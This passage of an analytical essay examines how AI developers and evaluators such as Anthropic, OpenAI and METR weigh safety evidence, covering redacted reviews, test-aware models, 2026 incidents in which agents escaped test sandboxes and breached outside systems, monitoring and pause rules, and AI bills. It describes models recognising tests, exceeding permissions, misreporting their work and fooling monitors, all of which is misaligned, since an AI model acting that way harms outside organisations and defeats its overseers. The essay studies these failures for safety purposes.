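| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment that affects behaviour in most situations | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Safeguards are likely to mitigate it |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate it |
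| 7 | Anthropic's list of ways things could go wrong | Sufficient |
| 8 | Misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Risk is low |

The first claim supports much of the rest. Anthropic treats not having observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is none. This is reasonable only if Anthropic would have noticed a misaligned model. Like METR's argument from silence, the argument is only as strong as the chance that a problem would have become known.

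If claim 1 is false, several of the other claims weaken. Claim 3, for instance, has four supporting arguments, which concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned ones, the training of the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. If someone starts with even odds on severe misalignment and each argument cuts the odds to a third, the four together cut them to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that claim 1 is false and that none of the four arguments would then reveal anything, the probability is about 10%. Further arguments of the same kind could hardly reduce it, because the remaining doubt is almost all about claim 1.

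According to Claim 5, a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them where Anthropic is monitoring, so Anthropic would probably catch at least one and respond. If monitors catch each attempt with a probability of 20%, a model that tries 20 times goes undetected only about 1% of the time. A model that knows where the monitors are can avoid detection much more often. If the model copies itself out of the company, one successful attempt may also be enough to cause irreversible harm, which Anthropic treats separately.

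Anthropic lists four limitations, all concerning things its methods might miss. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow. Models might recognise tests more often than it believes. And some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this adds little independence because Anthropic developed both Claude and the models being assessed.

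### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Incidents can weaken a safety claim much faster than a period without them can support it.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic also retroactively worsened its assessment for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The lack of detected misuse during that time was partly due to this gap. In February, Anthropic had reported too little evidence. By August, the blog post adds, its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, so it kept a "low"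 rating for automated research with less conviction.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and base it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who work only from a report can find bad reasoning, but they could miss an error like the Nimrod's non-existent fire suppression system.

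Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Even an unused veto makes published reviews less informative. If a company can block critical reviews, the published ones will be more favorable on average than the full set written, unless every commission is announced in advance.

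### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research expected to learn little from its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6 because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Recent measurements suggest that the problem is growing. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (November 2026), Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests, which look for bad behaviour, and 36 capability tests, which measure what a model can do. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Models often notice that an environment looks fake, or that a task is a honeypot, a situation built to tempt them into misbehaving.

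That is worse than a general suspicion of being tested. A misaligned model that suspected every task equally would have to behave well all the time to be safe from discovery, but one that can pick out the alignment tests can behave well on those and misbehave elsewhere.

The effect on a good test result is easy to calculate. Let a be the chance that a misaligned model recognises the test, and suppose that it then always behaves well. If it doesn't recognise the test, it passes with probability q. Its total chance of passing is

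a + (1 − a) × q

Suppose q is 10%, an aligned model passes 95% of the time, and before the test there is a 10% chance that the model is misaligned.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 9.6% |

In the last row, the tester has learned almost nothing. Running more tests helps only if they differ in the clues that reveal them as tests. A model that has learned to recognize tests by their fake company names will pass fifty such tests as easily as one.

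An aligned model may recognise tests as well as a misaligned one, so recognition is not a sign of bad intentions. It also makes bad results harder to interpret, because a model may do something in an environment it believes is fake that it would not do in a real one. After stress-testing its alignment assessment, Anthropic considers it robust to evaluation awareness but still lists the problem among its limitations. Testers have other options, such as building tests from real work, reading the model's internals or monitoring its use inside the company. Monitoring records come from real work, so they can be better evidence than a contrived test, but they are also the kind of evidence that a company is least willing to publish.

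### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance to.

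Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers that somebody can grade. The estimates vary a lot with the method:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
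| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

The range in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives in the third row fit the data about equally well, so the public numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether progress has doubled.

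The cause is also uncertain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if they were right, researchers who set up experiments faster may still have to wait for training runs.

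METR had seen better evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to the opening statement of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely give its highest-level conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even insiders couldn't settle the matter by looking at the data.

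Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that the published numbers are only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and that a stronger case exists. That may be right, but readers can't check it. METR also reported seeing no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has to take one of the most alarming findings on trust.

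### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The study also let outsiders compare Anthropic's public August report with the private version. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low. It also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

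The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 1.5 and 2.6. There is then about a 46% chance that it exceeds 2. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, the chance is lower, but hardly low enough to rule out a doubling. "Not yet" is a fair summary of the central estimate, but it omits the uncertainty Anthropic knew about.

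Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025, the company would have needed stronger safeguards if a model had plausibly crossed the threshold. Under the new policy, a plausible crossing mainly affected what the company told people, and the public version left out the doubt. Confidentiality can hardly have been the reason, since the private wording was public by November and contains nothing that would help a rival train a model.

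METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. As in the spring, the reviewers accepted the main conclusion but objected to how the company had supported or described it. In the spring, however, they could explain most of their reasons.

### Verifiable to whom

After the November study, a few METR employees could check the claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled, but the evidence was not disclosed to anyone else. Other readers have to rely on METR's judgment, and how reliable that is depends on METR's skill and independence.

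Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts METR's independence and power. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties might have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The November study is some evidence of METR's independence, because METR published a conclusion that was less comfortable than Anthropic's own wording. The study doesn't resolve the doubt about METR's power, because METR can publish its disagreement but can't delay a model.

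Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October, while the study was still under way. It said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people, with company equipment and workspace. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. If the new categories are as narrow as they sound, the next assessment of this kind should include more of its evidence.

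#### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It gave a narrower reason for the November redactions, saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

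This is partly self-interest, but it is also a safety argument. If a document explains how one company doubled its speed, publishing it as evidence of a danger could help other companies double theirs and create the same danger. Anthropic had the same difficulty with an earlier jump in capability at the time of Mythos. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains to human research, and said this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support in public.

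Companies apparently find it easier to discuss in public how well they supervise their AI agents than how they train them. In early 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

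Anthropic says in one of its risk reports that it removes commercially sensitive text when the public benefit doesn't justify revealing it. It gives the full text to many of its technical employees and to some outside reviewers, and asks reviewers to comment on the redactions. This review is a useful check, but the company still decides whether the benefit justifies disclosure. It bears the commercial cost of disclosure and gets only a small part of the public benefit, so it is likely to withhold too much even if it acts in good faith.

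#### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and good scores may show only that training taught a model to game the tests. Cotra therefore thinks that checking the companies' existing claims would achieve little, and that the field first needs much more concrete evidence, from the companies and from outside investigators who form and test their own hypotheses.

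Cotra wants this evidence to be public for three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published work, because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry could contribute, and they would also suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from speed. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. The last point is a good answer to Gyges, because readers who can see the evidence don't need to trust METR's judgement as much.

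The first reason is much stronger for safety methods than for the November study. Everyone is safer if rivals learn how Anthropic monitors its agents, but the race may speed up if they learn how it accelerates research. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to make some redactions to protect intellectual property. The argument is therefore strongest for evidence about safeguards and incidents, and weakest for evidence about capabilities, where the information that reveals a danger is often also a trade secret.

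#### Levels of assurance

An earlier proposal relies more on trusted intermediaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) argues that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would read the confidential material and publish their conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full one.

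Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence such a conclusion deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. They need level 4 to rule out that the company has deceived them about something important. Level 1 corresponds to the best practice of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of advanced models. Level 2, with deeper access and less reliance on the company's statements, is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

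By these descriptions, the October review of the misalignment section ranks near the bottom, because it took the company's report as given. The November study went well beyond that, but METR still worked from records that Anthropic chose to provide. The levels would help readers see this difference, which the phrase "external review" hides, but wouldn't help them judge the redacted evidence.

The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Auditors can verify a claim only if it is precise and there is a standard for judging it. Cotra complains that both the precision and the standard are missing, and the investigations Cotra wants could supply them. Until then, certifying that a company follows its own policy may establish very little.

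Who needs to see the evidence depends on who makes the decision. A regulator with the power to refuse a model could read the evidence in private, as long as somebody could hold the regulator to account. But Anthropic alone had the power to make most of the decisions in these reports. Legislators and the public were deciding whether to change that, and they had only the redacted version. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the rest. People who can act on the evidence would then see it, and Anthropic's rivals would not, provided that Congress kept it secret.

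Private access doesn't prevent a review from going out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. The August report described models as they stood on 15 July. On 5 November, almost four months later, METR published its review of the section on automated research. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made more progress in that time than it would previously have made in seven months.

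## The agent incidents of 2026 and OpenAI's new demand for evidence

METR could treat the lack of reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field of research as evidence that it hadn't, because such a model would be hard to hide. Break-ins by AI agents are easier to miss. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered other organisations' computer systems, and some of these intrusions went unnoticed for months.

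### When the breaches happened and who knew

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic started searching its own records on 23 July. Its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all such tests that day and had identified three cases by 24 July.

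In each case, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and the model attacked real organisations. In one attack, it reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems ran. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

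Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Those affected learned of it |
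|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | By 21 July | By 21 July | By 21 July, when OpenAI went public |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | June | By September | September |
| Three Claude models, three organisations | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July but had not reached one organisation by 30 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September |

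The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions themselves. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow either to notice the breach or to report it. Either way, an assessor who checked the public record in August would have found nothing about the breach.

Incidents can also occur when testers intend a model to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

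### How far a clean record depends on the search

For its first review, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and examined about 141,000 of them. The agent missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. The set included the January case.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

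Before the first review, Anthropic knew of no breach in those 141,006 runs. Someone who took that to mean there were none would have concluded by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 run in 47,000 ended in a breach. The review found six such runs, or 1 in 23,500, which is twice that upper bound. The estimate failed mainly because nobody had checked the runs for breaches, though the runs also weren't fully independent, since four of the six were repeats of one exercise.

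The bound can take this into account. Let p be the chance that a trial fails and d the chance that somebody notices a failure when it happens. A trial then puts a failure on the record with probability pd, and the chance of a clean record after n trials is

(1 − pd)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives pd ≈ 3/n for small pd, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/(nd)

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 tasks with no known failure. If somebody would have noticed every failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If d, the chance that somebody notices a failure, is 0.1, the bound is 3/(10,000 × 0.1), or 0.3%, the same as for 1,000 tasks under perfect observation. When nd is below 3, the formula gives a bound above 100%, and the clean record is practically useless as evidence.

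Assessors can't calculate d, the probability that a search finds a given failure, from a clean record, but they can estimate it by checking how many known failures the search finds. Anthropic's wide search found all four known incidents. The probability of finding all four is d⁴, which is below 5% if d is less than 0.47. That suggests the search finds at least about half of all such cases. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. It also applies only to incidents that involve internet access. The first scan would have missed a model that falsified a result on an isolated computer.

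Some failures are also harder to detect than others. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents from its July report. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Suppose monitors detect 90% of mild failures and 10% of severe ones. After 10,000 tasks with no detected failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.033% for mild failures and 0.3% for severe ones.

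Finding an incident doesn't establish its cause, either. In July, Anthropic considered its cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude's reasoning regularly described the internet as part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the model's recklessness and its bias towards whatever interpretation allowed it to continue.

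The July report had also treated the newest of the three models as somewhat reassuring, because it stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran that incident, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

### What the incidents taught the developers

Incidents can reveal hazards that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. Once, OpenAI told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the instructions for its benchmark asked for public posting. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the results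 publicly.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI then recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

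Anthropic's experience supports that conclusion. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. After the incidents, it knew what to test. In a replica of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

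The lessons also spread quickly. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records within two days, and both companies tightened the security of their test environments within weeks. After Piper Alpha, nearly five years passed before the new offshore regulations came into force.

These lessons were tolerable because the damage was limited, though outsiders bore some of it without having agreed to. An epidemic would do far more harm. People can also learn from an incident only if somebody notices it. On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the long-running model. The next day it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It later explained that its monitoring had focused on internal use and its main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

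An assurance-based standard might have prevented Anthropic's incidents with little effort. The company relied on an untested claim that its test environment had no internet connection, and it admits that checking every possible route beforehand would have helped expose the problem. Assurance would have been harder for OpenAI, because its models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, and engineers can rarely show that a complex system contains no such flaw. OpenAI's engineers could still have added a second barrier or watched for an escape.

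### The finding that Astra "may" be Critical

In August, OpenAI had to make a decision about a model that had not been involved in any known incident. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

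OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk.

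On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold, and described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run while it trained on a smaller scale, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment.

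OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold, and that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

The doubt about Astra's abilities therefore lasted 25 days and turned out to be justified. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, people would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls. One case can't show how often such doubts are justified, but it shows that a strict default can impose little burden when experts can soon test the model. They could test whether Astra was able to break into a well-protected browser and operating system. Anthropic couldn't run a comparable test of Claude Opus 4's abilities with biological weapons.

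Alignment is harder to establish. OpenAI built honeypots from the hardest tasks in the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but even 100 tests without an attempt would only support an upper bound of 3% on the rate of attempts, and the evidence would be weaker if Astra recognised them as tests. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its replica, where the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

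OpenAI accepted that it must provide evidence of alignment before restarting the largest run, but it did not say in either announcement how much evidence would be enough.

Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

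### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI's August changes include a rule for missing evidence. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

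Whoever wants to continue bears the burden of proof, and a high standard makes sense because a pause costs little compared with a breach. Suppose a pause wastes $10,000 of computing time and a breach would cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability of a breach exceeds the threshold p* of 1 in 1,000, so the teams should pause even if 99 alerts out of 100 are false. They can resume once they can explain the alert.

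Under the rule, an agent could still have about an hour before anyone had to stop it, because OpenAI aimed to issue each alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. The long-running model had taken an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment.

OpenAI has since described faster controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report about it, says that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Where a person still has to give that instruction, most of the delay will come from deciding whether to give it.

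If the monitors raise no alert, the activity continues, so the rule's reliability depends on d. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three former OpenAI safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warn that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak had investigated why monitors became less able to follow the written reasoning of Astra-class models. If d halves from one model to the next, the new model needs a clean record twice as long to support the same bound.

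### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to document evidence that a whole training run is safe before continuing any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

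*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process would work. The safety case must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. In a dissent report, another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each can veto the run.

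Once training has begun, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

Individual vetoes make the review stricter than a majority vote would. Suppose each of three reviewers spots a fatal flaw half the time and wrongly objects to a sound run 10% of the time. If they judge independently, at least one will stop a dangerous run 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% under majority voting. They will also stop 27% of sound runs, compared with about 3%. That is a reasonable trade if a dangerous run would do much more harm than a delay.

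But the reviewers all read the same safety case and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same things. If they always agreed, the veto would add nothing. The dissent report can help by giving them a second account of the risk, if its author feels free to be blunt about a colleague's project.

卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected them to change. Under the guidelines, reviewers decide what standard of proof to apply.

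### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model had fallen short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its permissions and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

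The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned product because of bad test results, but not what it would do if the results were inconclusive. The tests refuted the claim that GPT-6.1 was at least as well behaved as the model it would replace, and an incident-based evaluator who counts failures in testing might also have rejected GPT-6.1.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor is also a limited standard. It is easy to apply and prevents a company from getting worse one release at a time, but the same rate of misbehaviour can do more damage if the new model is more capable. For example, a new model that still exceeds its permissions in 1 task out of 1,000 is more dangerous if it has learned to break into well-protected systems.

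### What the caution cost and who judged the evidence

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, though the share varies a lot between tasks. If those models used $1 billion of computing a year, monitoring them would cost about $200 million. That would be worth paying if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by at least two percentage points, but nobody has good data on how much monitoring lowers that chance.

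Delay was the other main drawback. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August. Some safety research was also delayed, although OpenAI moved it to the new secure environments first. The checks on Astra also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including cybersecurity defense. Shelving GPT-6.1 caused a modest commercial delay. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

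OpenAI decided for itself when the evidence was good enough. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, objects that employees made the safety decisions at every step of the Hugging Face incident. They decided how to test a model of unknown ability, what to do after discovering that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume. The group argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for these decisions, because the attorneys general who negotiated the restructuring had secured the nonprofit's control over safety.

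The shelved release is some evidence that OpenAI's judges don't simply approve whatever earns money. But outsiders can't tell how many other models passed narrowly, or whether the standard for passing changed.

The September guidelines would partly address this by giving auditors enough access to check a safety case. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised to embed outside auditors. Korbak and colleagues, writing after OpenAI fired them in October, urge the company to keep that promise. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". They dispute this and worry that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal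 has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If it has, people will also be less willing to write frank dissent reports.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The prospect of outside scrutiny helped even before the investigation began, because Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts, and through them the January break-in, while preparing records for METR.

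## Who must prove what under AI laws and bills

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided whether the evidence about their own models was good enough. Legislators can take that decision away from developers, and by 2026 some developers were asking them to. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

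Most AI safety laws and bills involve tests or risk assessments, so they sound alike. They differ most when the tests settle nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this over biological weapons in 2025, and according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, so did Google DeepMind. All three chose to add safeguards. Here is what four texts would require of a developer in that position:

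| Text | What must be shown, and by whom | To whom | If the tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first version (California bill, 2024) | Developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | A new state office | Safeguards during training, and no release while an unreasonable risk remains |
| SB 53 (California law, 2025) | Developer has published a safety framework and followed it | The public and the state | Release can go ahead unless the developer's own framework forbids it |
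| EU code of practice (2025) | Developer has found the risks "acceptable" | The EU's AI Office | More safeguards or more assessment before the developer proceeds |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Government can show a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | A federal judge | Release can go ahead |

All four texts in the table require developers to produce evidence, but that duty is different from the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, the government bears that burden, so it loses if the developer's evidence is inconclusive.

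### California's stricter bill and its successor

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the first version, developers of very large models would have to decide, before training, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer would have to rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon.

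A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, but had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety plan. Developers who lacked the evidence therefore had to add safeguards first, and the bill blocked a release only if those safeguards were not enough. Anthropic adopted a similar rule for itself that October, taking on the duty to rule out danger.

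Later versions of the bill replaced the determination with a "reasonable care" standard. Anthropic wanted to go further, and its letter on the bill, quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, recommended "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under this approach, the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of deciding in advance which precautions they should take.

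Under incident-based evaluation with large penalties, officials don't have to know which precautions work. But a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, society's expected loss is $5 billion and the company's is at most $500 million. The threat of a lawsuit would then justify spending only a tenth as much on precautions as the risk to society does.

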